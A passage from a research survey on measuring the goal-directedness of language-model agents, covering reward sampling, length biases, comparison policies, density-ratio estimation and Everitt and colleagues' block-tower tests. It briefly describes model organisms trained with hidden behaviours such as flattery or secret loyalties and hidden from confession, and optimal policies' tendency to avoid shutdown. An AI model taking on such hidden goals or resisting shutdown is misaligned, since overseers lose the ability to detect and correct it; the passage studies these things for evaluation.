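The next boundary includes the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Bjarnason and colleagues define an agent as a model together with its scaffold, and their results support this. With the same weights and temperature, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with another. Such a large gap in capability would probably change most behavioural scores of goal-directedness. The scaffold may also include a second model. Salle and colleagues tested a setup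 in which a smaller model summarised the history. They found that methods that discard more of the history, including this one, can lower some models' scores by up to 20 points on a test of replicating research papers.

The boundary can also be drawn around a whole team. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) treats the interaction of humans, AI agents and their environment as the system to study. Suppose one agent writes code quickly and carelessly while another rejects anything unsafe. Tested alone, the first agent looks indifferent to safety, but the team releases only safe code. MEG can in principle cover all the team's decisions together. For ten agents that each make 50 tool calls with 20 options per call, the maximum MEG would be about 1,500 nats. But MacDermott and colleagues' algorithms assume that every decision uses the full state, and each team member usually sees only its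 own part.

If the tester treats one member of a team as the agent, the rest of the team becomes part of the environment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) shows that the relation between agent and environment is symmetric, so swapping the actions and the observations swaps their roles. A tester could use a chat transcript to score the human user's pursuit of a goal, with the chatbot as the environment.

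*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This is a serious objection to using a score to settle whether a system really is an agent, but it matters less for comparing systems, because people can agree on a frame. The speed of a train also depends on the reference frame, but people who agree to measure it relative to the ground get the same answer.

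Unlike physicists converting speeds, however, testers have no exact rules for converting G or MEG from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues suggest that one might choose frames by how well they predict or explain behaviour, but leave this for future work. Until someone develops this idea, the most useful unit for a safety test is probably the system that people will run, including its prompt, tools, temperature and method of summarising.

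## Which rewards to draw, and over what

To calculate G for a language model, a tester first draws random goals. Xu and Rivera's uniform reward sampling (URS) gives each state or transition its own independent reward. This causes no problem in a world of ten states, but on text it can give every policy the same score, which follows from the definition of G.

Suppose that every output has the same number of tokens, that the model may write any token at any point, and that each finished output has an independent reward from the same distribution. For any two deterministic policies π and π′, we can relabel the tokens in each context, working forwards from the first token, so that the token π writes takes the name of the one π′ writes. This turns π into π′ and only shuffles the finished outputs. Shuffling independent rewards from one distribution does not change their probabilities, so random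 rewards lead to π as often as to π′. All policies are therefore equally likely under URS, as they are when the tester picks every action at random, and G = 1 for all of them.

With two tokens and two steps, for example, there are three contexts (the start, and one after each possible first token), so there are eight policies. Each of the four outputs is equally likely to be the best, and in the branch that the policy does not enter, each of the two outputs is equally likely to be the better one. Each policy therefore has a probability of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. At full size, a model that solves every problem and a lookup table of random characters would both score 1.

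The argument also holds if rewards attach to individual tokens, or if the tester discounts later rewards or accepts policies that are only nearly optimal, because these changes apply equally to all texts of the same length.

The argument fails in a gridworld because several routes lead to the same square. A high reward on square A gives a robot on A a reason to stay and a robot on B a reason to move to A, so the best actions on the two squares are linked. The branches of a text never rejoin, so a reward on one output doesn't affect what is best to write in a different branch. Xu and Rivera's worlds with random transitions, where hardly any policy was optimal more than once, similarly lacked structure.

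### Outputs of different lengths

Real models can stop early by writing an end marker, so some choices end the output while others lead to another choice. Suppose the model can write "yes", "no" or the end marker, and has at most two steps. There are seven finished outputs: an empty one, two with one word and four with two words. The model has three options in each of three contexts, so there are 27 policies.

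If each finished output has an independent reward and there is no discounting, the empty output has the highest reward in one draw out of seven. Nine policies stop at once, differing only in what they would have done after a first word, so each has a probability of 1/7 × 1/9 = 1/63 and a score of 27/63 = 3/7. Three outputs start with "yes" and three with "no", so each opening is best in three draws out of seven. Nine policies open with each word and split that probability equally, so each of these 18 policies has a probability of 3/7 × 1/9 = 1/21 and a score of 27/21 = 9/7.

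The test therefore gives longer outputs higher scores. Stopping in a given context divides a policy's score by the number of finished outputs that would still have been possible after one more token, which is 3 in the example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, stopping ten tokens before the limit divides the score by about 10^45. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, the best output under random rewards reaches the limit 99,999 times in 100,000.

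This is the tendency to keep options open that Turner and colleagues found in optimal policies, with the end marker corresponding to shutdown. In text, however, most of the options are strings of gibberish that nobody would count as separate outcomes. A tester who relied on the score alone would rate a rambling model as more goal-directed than one that answers the question and stops.

### How far ahead the rewards count

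Discounting changes this bias and can reverse it. In the same example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a reward at the second step counts γ times as much as one at the first, stopping at once is optimal when the reward for the empty output is higher than γ times the best of the other six. The best of six such rewards averages 5/7, so the probability that stopping at once is optimal is (1 − 5γ/7)/2. Each policy that stops at once scores three times this probability.

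| Discount factor γ | Score if the policy stops at once | Score if it writes something |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Close to 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 |

A very short-sighted system stops whenever the empty output has a positive reward, and otherwise writes something to postpone the penalty. If the tester draws rewards between 0 and 1 instead, there are no penalties to postpone, and as the discount factor γ approaches 0, the scores approach 3 for stopping and 0 for writing. Without discounting, the two ranges give identical scores.

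Researchers who train language models usually set γ = 1. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) treats text generation as an undiscounted problem of indefinite length, with a reward only when the model writes the end marker. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, also note that training from human feedback typically uses no discount factor. A tester who copied this convention would get the strongest bias towards length in the table.

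The convention also limits the goals that a tester can represent. If the problem ends with the answer, no reward can depend on whether the user comes back tomorrow or whether a program still works next month. In a longer conversation, the end marker passes the turn to the user instead of ending the problem, so stopping rules out fewer options. The tester then needs a model of how the user will reply.

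### A reward that fits any model

Instead of drawing rewards at random, a tester could look for one that explains the model's behaviour. Such a reward always exists, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. The general proof in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) uses a reward function that makes a deterministic policy the only optimal one. If the policy is stochastic, any other policy that takes only the same actions is also optimal, whatever probabilities it gives them.

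For language models there is a reward that matches even the probabilities. Developers often train a model π to earn a reward *r* while penalizing it for departing from a reference model π_ref, usually an earlier version of the same model. They maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the model's answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

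π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now take any model at all and set

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The exponential becomes π/π_ref, π_ref cancels and Z(x) is 1, so the optimal policy is the model itself. Under this reward, the model's expected reward equals its penalty, and every other model's expected reward is smaller than its penalty.

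Suppose the reference model answers "yes" half the time and the model under test does so 80% of the time. With β = 1, the reward is ln 1.6 = 0.47 for "yes" and ln 0.4 = −0.92 for "no". A model that always answered "yes" would get a reward of 0.47 but incur a penalty of 0.69. The 80% model is exactly optimal, and would be even if its preference for "yes" came from a bug, because the log-ratio reward depends only on how the model differs from the reference, not on what caused the difference.

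Rafailov and Sharma's team also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has this form for some model, apart from bonuses that depend only on the prompt. If we ignore those bonuses and fix the reference and β, each model is therefore optimal for exactly one reward function. Counting the reward functions for which a model is optimal gives one for every model, so scores can differ only if the tester makes some reward functions more likely than others.

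The same holds token by token. *From r to Q* shows that there is always some reward function under which a language model's scores for the next token equal the best achievable future reward, including the penalty and a bonus for randomness. The paper adds that this function "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The existence of such a reward is therefore no evidence that the model has a goal. A log-ratio reward can still be useful. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a similar reward from a model trained on demonstrations and uses it for further training.

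### Rewards on outcomes and concepts

Xu and Rivera suggest defining rewards over human concepts, which they describe as patterns in the environment, instead of over individual states. For a language model, this would mean that texts with the same meaning or effect share a reward. Different texts then lead to the same outcome, much as different routes lead to the same square, and the relabelling argument no longer applies.

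Suppose an interviewer writes down only the last word of each of the seven outputs, which leaves three outcomes: "yes", "no" and no answer. Each outcome gets an independent reward, with no discounting, and the tester chooses at random among equally good policies. Of the 27 policies, 12 now score 2.25 and the other 15 score 0. These 12 policies would finish on the same answer whichever word came first. Stopping at once no longer lowers the score, and the test detects something like consistent pursuit of an answer.

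If the interviewer writes down the *first* word instead, all 27 policies score 1. After the first word, nothing the model does can change the outcome, so all later choices are equally good. Both ways of taking notes are reasonable, but a model that would change its "yes" to "no" and its "no" to "yes" scores 0 under the earlier method and 1 under this one.

For an agent that uses tools, the outcomes might be a repaired program, a deleted log or an email sent to a customer. The tester must be able to list these outcomes and check which one occurred. The result also depends on how finely the tester divides them. Suppose the list contains one way of being switched off and nine ways of staying on, with an independent reward for each. The highest reward then goes to a way of staying on in 90% of draws. Merging those nine into a single outcome reduces this to half.

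Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar dependence. A distribution that rewards only the shutdown state makes shutdown the most powerful state by their measure. Their theorems cover every way of rearranging a distribution's rewards among the states, so they don't rely on a single distribution. But someone still has to decide which states to include, and there is no obvious list for text.

### Sparse, short or easily learned goals

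Sparsity was Xu and Rivera's main safeguard against contrived goals, but it does not help here. Placing rewards on a few randomly chosen outputs still treats all outputs alike, so every policy of fixed length again scores 1. In the seven-output example, suppose a single output, equally likely to be any of the seven, has a positive reward. The scores are then 3/7 for stopping at once and 9/7 for the rest, as before. If the reward is equally likely to be positive or negative, the scores become 0.64 and 1.18, so the bias towards length is smaller but still present.

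Whether a reward is sparse can also depend on how the tester writes it down. Rafailov and Hejna's team use an older theorem that the optimal policy stays the same if a system receives part of its reward early and that part is subtracted from its reward at the end. A sparse reward of 10 for a correct solution therefore sets the same goal as a denser one that gives 2 after each of four correct steps and 2 at the end, provided the model loses the early rewards if the solution turns out to be wrong.

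Description length is a better measure of simplicity in this respect. Under the weights that Orseau and colleagues consider, which halve with each extra bit of description, a log-ratio reward for a large model would get almost no weight, because describing it means describing the whole model. This weighting assumes that goals worth detecting have short descriptions in the chosen language. "Use the letter *e* as often as possible" takes one line in a programming language and "be kind" takes a very long program, although the two are about equally short in English.

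Translating a program from one general-purpose programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. When predicting a long sequence, the evidence soon outweighs this constant. The choice of language matters more when weighting goals, because a difference of 100 bits changes a goal's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that the choice of language makes a related measure of intelligence "entirely subjective". That measure averages a system's performance over all computable environments, giving simple ones more weight.

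*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that requiring a "natural" language, meaning one that a short program in some reference language can interpret, only moves the choice to the reference language. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy expects the utility function inferred from a policy to be fairly stable under a change of language only if the policy is highly agentic, since there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock. If so, the method is less dependable for systems whose agency is in doubt than for systems that are plainly agents.

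Xu and Rivera also suggest measuring how compressible a goal is using the inductive biases of the network under study (what it learns easily) instead of an arbitrary programming language. This assumes that networks tend to end up with goals they can learn easily. However, ease of learning depends on the network's design, its earlier training and the training algorithm. The measure also risks circularity, because a policy that this kind of network learns easily will be common among the comparison policies and so get a high score, even if it is only a habit. The taxi classifiers may have had a similar fault if they were detecting traces of Q-learning.

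### Goals written in words

A tester could also write goals in ordinary language, such as "finish the report before noon" or "keep the customer from cancelling", and have a person, a program or another model score how well each outcome meets them. This excludes nearly all gibberish and covers goals that are neither sparse nor short in code. It depends on the scorer understanding the goal, because the scorer's mistakes become part of the reward.

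Several recent systems generate goals in this way, though for purposes other than measuring goal-directedness.

- In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model reads the history of states and goals and proposes the next goal for a learning agent. The paper notes that designers often restrict the possible goals to a subset that is valid and executable for the task.
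- *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) has a model explore a set of tools and then write tasks, each with a program that checks whether an agent has succeeded. The same model then trains on the tasks it has written. The checking program removes the need for a judge, but limits the tasks to those that a program can check.
- *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) uses a language model to propose goals that a user might have, revise them as the conversation continues and estimate how plausible each set of goals is.
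- Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, have a language model write reward functions as code and improve them by evolutionary search until they explain an expert's behaviour. They tested this on simulated robots, a gridworld with language instructions and tasks on Android phones.

The last two look for goals that fit one user or one expert, whereas G requires a spread of goals chosen without reference to the policy under test. The first two come closer, but they choose goals to help an agent explore or learn. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* acknowledges that its generated tasks may not match the distribution of real ones. This mismatch is acceptable in training if the skills carry over, but G depends directly on the distribution of goals.

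Suppose an assistant receives ten requests and can comply with or refuse each one, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 policies. If 90% of the goals on the tester's list make it best to comply every time and 10% make it best to refuse every time, "always comply" scores 0.9 × 1,024, or about 922, and "always refuse" scores about 102. Reversing the proportions swaps the two scores. The wording of the goals also affects the scores, because "be brief", "keep it short" and "use few words" count as three goals if the tester draws sentences with equal probability.

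A list of goals can still be biased if a language model chooses them. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared people with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a task where the learner decides what to work on. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either exploited a single solution or performed surprisingly badly, and separate runs of the same model varied little. A tester who drew goals from any of these five models would therefore risk getting much the same goal repeatedly. All five are more than a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

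Models also have trouble drawing at random when the distribution is known. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that current models can identify the distribution they should sample from but don't sample from it accurately. The error is in the probabilities the model assigns, so a different sampling method corrects only part of it, and better prompts had limited success. The simplest workaround is to have a model or a group of people write a long list of goals, merge the duplicates, and let ordinary software pick from it at random. That makes the draw fair, but the list still reflects whoever wrote it. A tester can check how much this matters by calculating G with lists from several independent groups, and should distrust any ranking of models that changes between lists.

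## Drawing comparison policies for a language model

G compares policies, so the tester needs more than a list of goals and their rewards. The tester also needs many policies that are optimal, or nearly optimal, for rewards from the list, and many others chosen without regard to reward. A computer can produce both kinds for a world of ten states. For a language model, nobody can compute the optimal policies, and the random ones are easy to draw but almost useless.

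The usual algorithms find an optimal policy by computing the value of every state. There are far too many possible texts for that, and most goals also depend on how people and software react to the text. For example, nobody knows how well the best possible policy would keep customers from cancelling, so a tester can't say how close to optimal a given model is.

When a task is small enough to solve exactly, a model's choices can be compared with those of known decision rules, but no such comparison exists for open-ended work. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models on a small task under different objectives and measured how far each model's choices were from four known rules, including full planning and a rule that looks only one step ahead. The rule that fitted best depended on the training objective.

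### Random text is too easy to recognise

A policy drawn by uniform policy sampling (UPS) writes gibberish, which a classifier can recognise from only a few words. The classifier can then be almost perfectly accurate while its estimate of G is badly wrong. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments it appeared whenever the KL divergence (the average logarithm of the density ratio) exceeded about 20 nats. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its text carries one nat of randomness per token, the divergence from uniformly random text is ln 100,000 − 1, or about 10.5 nats, per token. Two tokens are enough to pass 20 nats, and the divergence for a 1,000-token answer is about 500 times that threshold.

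The problem comes from the limited number of examples. Suppose the training set contains 10,000 random policies and none writes a sentence. The classifier can learn that sentences are rare among random policies, but the data look the same whether the true frequency is one in a million or one in 10^1,000. Collecting more examples hardly helps. In one of Rhodes and colleagues' tests, the error fell only linearly as the number of examples grew exponentially.

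The scores therefore saturate, and the test would measure fluency. A model that solves hard problems and a program that copies sentences from old newspapers would both get a *p* close to 1, because neither writes gibberish.

### One trained model for each reward

The obvious substitute for an optimal policy is a trained one. The tester samples goals and uses reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of a pretrained model on each one. Xu and Rivera did the equivalent for the taxi.

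However, reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model produces. If the best behaviour for some goal has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each attempt, it has only about a 10% chance of occurring at all in 100,000 attempts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies this dependence by giving base models different initial probabilities of producing a particular quotation, then rewarding them for producing it.

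The starting model can matter as much as the reward. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training) of the open model OLMo. Both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one checkpoint solved 8.5% and the best run from the other solved 55%. At least one of these runs therefore did not produce a near-optimal policy for "solve the problem", so a tester can't assume that rewarding correct answers will produce one.

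Mao and colleagues also trained models on rewards decided by coin toss, which don't depend on whether an answer is correct. In one experiment, they compared a checkpoint from the end of pretraining with one from slightly later, after the developers had begun using more carefully chosen data. Both learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

| Source of the answers | Model trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Accuracy in best run |
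|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Because the gaps between the average and the best run are large, one run per reward also gives a very noisy sample. The results depend on the prompts too. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, and the best run's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

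These effects differ between model families. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard maths test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards, while Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama and attributed it to contaminated training data. Given the first 60% of each test problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for more than half of them, and a Llama model for fewer than 4%. Contamination can't be the whole explanation, since Mao and colleagues saw gains on newly generated problems.

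The experiments show that training can strengthen a model's existing tendencies, whatever the reward. They used coin tosses, whereas uniform reward sampling (URS) fixes one random reward for each outcome, but the same problem could arise. A hundred models trained from one Qwen checkpoint, each on a different goal, may all change in similar ways, and a classifier could mistake those shared changes for a sign of goal-directedness.

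### Stopping early and weighting by performance

Xu and Rivera's early stopping takes little compute to produce imperfect policies, but the tester has to know how close a policy's reward is to the best possible. With a language model, the tester can know this only if the reward has an obvious maximum, such as passing every software test. Early stopping is also more likely to produce policies close to the starting model than other policies that earn the same reward. A classifier trained on such policies may learn to detect how long a model has trained.

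Weighting by performance avoids new training. The tester collects a pool of existing models, measures the average reward *J* each one earns for a sampled goal, and draws a model with probability proportional to exp(*J*/β). Suppose three models earn 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With β = 0.2, the tester has an 87% chance of drawing the best model and a 2% chance of drawing the worst. With β = 1, the chances are 47% and 21%. The tester has to choose β, and the scale of the rewards also matters, because multiplying all the rewards by 5 has the same effect as dividing β by 5.

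This method also does not separate capability from goal-directedness. A strong model usually does better than a weak one at finishing a report, calming a customer and repairing a program, so it would be drawn often for nearly every goal in the list. It would score high even if it only followed its instructions. The pool is also limited to existing models, which are mostly assistants with similar training.

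### Closer baselines

The tester can also change the other side of the ratio by replacing random text with something harder to distinguish from a trained model. Xu and Rivera use URS as a step between UPS and sparse rewards, and they propose two more intermediate baselines. In uniform value sampling, the tester draws a value for every state, then draws a reward function that fits those values, and takes an optimal policy for that reward function. In uniform trajectory sampling, the tester draws a path through the environment and then a reward function that makes the path optimal. Applied directly to text, both would again produce mostly gibberish, because almost all possible paths are gibberish.

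Rhodes and colleagues use a longer chain of intermediate data sets to estimate the ratio between two very different distributions. They train a classifier for each neighbouring pair and multiply the estimated ratios. For text, a tester could replace the end of a model's answer with random tokens, extending the random section a little at each step. To keep every step within 20 nats, the tester could replace only about two tokens at a time, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would need roughly 500 steps.

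Each classifier in the chain learns from two neighbouring data sets, but the tester applies it to text from the far ends. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, used two narrow bell curves and three intermediate distributions to show that this can cause errors. Every classifier was accurate on its own training data, yet the product of their estimated ratios was wrong. Rhodes and colleagues had noticed the mismatch but found no problem in their own experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared most of their parameters. Srivastava and colleagues instead train a single classifier to sort examples from all the distributions. The difference between its scores for two classes gives the logarithm of the density ratio between them. This works only if the intermediate distributions overlap with both ends. *Dequantified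 Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) points out that the ratio is ill-defined where two distributions barely overlap.

A chain could also run through the weights of models instead of their text. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, average a base model with a fine-tuned version of it:

W = (1 − q) · W_base + q · W_tuned.

The average is the base model at *q* = 0 and the fine-tuned model at *q* = 1. Wang and colleagues use it to preserve a model's general abilities, but varying *q* would also give a tester a series of fluent policies between the two.

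The simplest baseline is the pretrained model itself. It writes fluently, so a classifier can no longer succeed by spotting gibberish. The score then measures how later training changed the model, and anything goal-like learned in pretraining counts as part of the baseline. But a pretrained model is a single policy, and the ratio needs a distribution of policies. Models trained on rewards assigned by coin toss could provide one, since they go through the same process as models trained on real rewards but have no goal to learn. Comparing against them would control for some side effects of training, though Mao and colleagues' results suggest that such models may get better at the task anyway.

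### Cost and access

The researchers who ran the taxi experiments worried that each comparison policy might need about as much training as the model under test. If so, training 100 of them would take 100 times as much compute as the training stage under study. Even if each needed only 1% of that training, together they would take as much compute as the stage itself. They can all start from the same pretrained model, so the tester does not have to repeat pretraining.

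Reusing trained models could reduce the computation needed. *PoEM* (2026) starts with small Qwen models trained from the same starting point, each on a different reward, and predicts the policy that training on a new reward would produce. This can work because rewards appear in an exponent in the formula for an optimal policy with a penalty for leaving the reference model, so adding two rewards multiplies their effects on the odds. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" half the time. If training on one reward raises this to 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and training on another raises it to 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1), training on the sum should give odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, so *PoEM* checks its predictions against models trained on the new reward. For a mixture of rewards for correct answers and for length, it predicted how both accuracy and length would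 change. A tester could use this method to draw policies for thousands of reward mixtures, but only for rewards that the original set covers.

Most of these methods require the model's weights. Without them, a tester can't start comparison policies from the same pretrained model, average models, read internal activations or compute the probability the model assigns to a given text. The tester can still train a classifier on what the model writes, using comparison policies built from an open model, but differences between the two model families could hide any difference in goal-directedness. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes tests that need inside access, because they use checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3.

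### The LLaMA-2 experiment

Xu and Rivera made the only attempt so far to apply the sampling ratio to a language model, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. Instead of sampling rewards, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on worked solutions to school maths problems and varied how much of each solution counted in training. The "dense" version, which stood in for URS, learned from its prediction of every token. The "sparse" versions, which stood in for uniform sparsity sampling (USS), learned from only one or ten random tokens per solution. All training used LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and ran on a single graphics processor.

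They then trained classifiers on activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The first learned to distinguish the one-token model from the dense model, both fine-tuned on the GSM8K problem set. When tested on models fine-tuned on a different set, Orca Math, it rated the one-token model most likely to be sparse, the dense model least likely, and the ten-token model in between, although its training data included no ten-token model. The second classifier, trained on the ten-token and dense models, rated the one-token model as sparser than the ten-token model. The results changed little with a different random seed.

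Xu and Rivera report that accuracy for the dense loss was above 70% and rose with longer training. They also tried the one-token classifier on a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The classifier identified that model as sparse with about 66% accuracy. They call this result tentative and the language-model results as a whole inconclusive.

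### What the classifier detected

The classifier probably detected how much training signal a model had received. The dense loss averages the losses on all the tokens in a solution. The sparse loss uses one random token, and its average over many draws equals the dense loss, apart from small differences in how the two versions weight long and short solutions. Both versions therefore train the model to imitate the solutions, but the sparse version provides less information per example. A sparse reward, by contrast, leaves the model free to reach the rewarded outcome by any route.

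The sparse loss may not have worked as described, either. The printed code draws random positions once for the model's predictions and again for the correct tokens. Unless the two draws match, the model is trained to predict the token from the wrong position. In a 100-token solution, two draws of one position would match 1% of the time. The explanation beside the code mentions the *last* tokens instead of random ones, which would mean that the one-token model was trained only on the last token of each solution. Either way, the classifier could have separated the models because they had learned different tasks.

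Each classifier also learned from many activations but only two fine-tuned models. This is a limitation because G is a ratio between distributions of policies, and any accidental difference between two models is enough to tell them apart. The transfer to Orca Math makes a purely accidental result less likely, but both data sets consist of school maths. Xu and Rivera also warn that the classifier may have picked up a quirk of their fine-tuning process, since they tested no other kind of model.

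*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) later supported that warning. It examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models built on seven base models. Their activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text differed from the base model's in ways that revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. An AI investigator with this information identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. In the LLaMA-2 experiment, the models in each comparison were trained on the same subject, but denser training may simply have left a stronger trace.

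The DPO result is also hard to interpret because of how DPO trains the model. Xu and Rivera count DPO as sparse because it makes one update per sequence of text. But its loss depends on the total probability of each answer, to which every token contributes, so every token receives a training signal. Xu and Rivera do not report how the classifier rated a model trained densely on the same data.

There was also little reason to expect a USS-against-URS classifier to work here, since the same comparison had failed in the random MDPs, where the two procedures have exact definitions. The LLaMA-2 results show that activations can carry information about the density of a training signal across two similar data sets, but not that the classifier measured goal-directedness.

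### Models trained on different goals

Training has since moved closer to the sparse rewards that the experiment tried to imitate. In the reinforcement learning behind current reasoning models and agents, a program typically checks the final answer or runs tests, and the model receives one number for the whole attempt. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) writes the objective as the expected value of a single reward between 0 and 1, given after the sequence ends. A 1,000-token answer, which would supply 1,000 targets for imitation, then supplies only one pass-or-fail result. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment with real sparse rewards instead of a thinned-out imitation loss.

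Several recent projects have produced sets of models that differ in their rewards or goals. *PoEM* comes closest to what G needs. It includes models trained on 20 rewards that a program can calculate from the text, such as readability, formality or variety of vocabulary, and others trained on published reward models. But *PoEM* chose these rewards instead of drawing them at random. The rewards also judge single answers, so none of the models had to pursue a goal through a long task.

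Other sets come from research on "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, with smaller Qwen versions. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 smaller models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and 96 more that learned a quirk from another model's answers.

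| Set of models | How the models differ | Limitation as comparison policies |
|---|---|---|
| *PoEM* | Reward | Small models, single answers, chosen rewards |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Hidden behaviour, two ways of instilling it, two ways of training against confession | Learned from example chats or documents, not from rewards |
| Szablewski and colleagues | Quirk, training method, base model | Only three quirks, which are closer to habits than goals |
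| Mao and colleagues | Starting checkpoint, prompts, random rewards | Coin-toss rewards contain no goal, so these models suit the baseline |

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then tried to identify the quirk from the models' activations. Their success varied widely with the training method and the base model, and the quirk was generally much harder to identify in models that had learned from another model's answers. A classifier trained on models produced by one method might therefore recognise the method and miss the same behaviour when it arose in another way.

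The same problem arises when reading the models' text instead of their activations. Wang and colleagues gave a language model a few examples and asked it to distinguish the reasoning of models trained to follow a hidden decision rule from that of their base models. The reasoning of 80 models trained by imitation was easy to recognise, scoring 0.47 on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the base model. Retraining them with DPO on the same rules made their reasoning significantly more natural.

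Sheshadri and colleagues' set includes every behaviour under all four combinations of training methods, so a tester could train a classifier on three combinations and test it on the fourth. If its accuracy fell to chance, that would show it had learned to recognise the training method. The same check would work for models trained on sampled rewards, with a baseline of coin-toss models from the same checkpoint and prompts. None of these projects has used its models to estimate G.

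## Tests that give the model a goal and measure its effort

A tester can state a goal in the prompt and compare the model with itself, which avoids the need for a set of comparison policies. Nobody has yet drawn up a suitable set for a language model. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues take this approach and define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They measure what a model can do on small parts of a task, calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compare that with its actual performance.

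Their score, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is

GD = ( E[R_π] − E[R_π₀] ) / ( max over π′ in Π_c of E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀] ),

where R is the total reward on the task, π is the model's policy, π₀ picks actions at random, and Π_c contains all policies with the model's level of ability *c*.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. For one set of blocks, a random choice gives 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds a tower of 17 cm. Its GD is (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67, so it achieved two thirds of the improvement over chance that it was capable of. A model that measures blocks badly might be able to reach only 16 cm, and would then score 1 for a 16 cm tower. A score of 0 means the model performed at chance, and a score above 1 means the tester underestimated the model's abilities.

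### Building towers from blocks

The blocks in the study were between 5 and 10 cm tall. In some tasks the model had to measure them, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The prompt explained this error and set no limit on the number of measurements. If one block is 9 cm tall and another 8 cm, a model that measures each once has a 20% chance of judging the shorter one to be taller. With four measurements of each, the chance falls to 5%.

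There were four main tasks:

- Information Gathering: the model measures the blocks and builds the tallest tower it can from two of them.
- Cognitive Effort: the model knows the heights and divides all the blocks into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible. It only has to state its answer. Five blocks allow 15 divisions.
- Plan and Execute: the model also has to build the two towers. Each command has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each reply from the environment has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
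- Combined: the model has to measure the blocks, plan the two towers and build them.

Everitt and colleagues tested the abilities behind these tasks separately. To test measuring, for example, they asked the model for the height of a single block and recorded its error. They then used these errors to simulate the Information Gathering task. The simulation took the blocks from a real run, added one of the recorded errors to each true height, chose the two blocks that now looked tallest and noted their true combined height. The average over 10,000 repetitions estimates how well the model would do if it fully used its measuring ability. The simulations for the other tasks also used records of how many divisions the model could think of, how accurately it judged them, and how reliably it built a division that the prompt specified.

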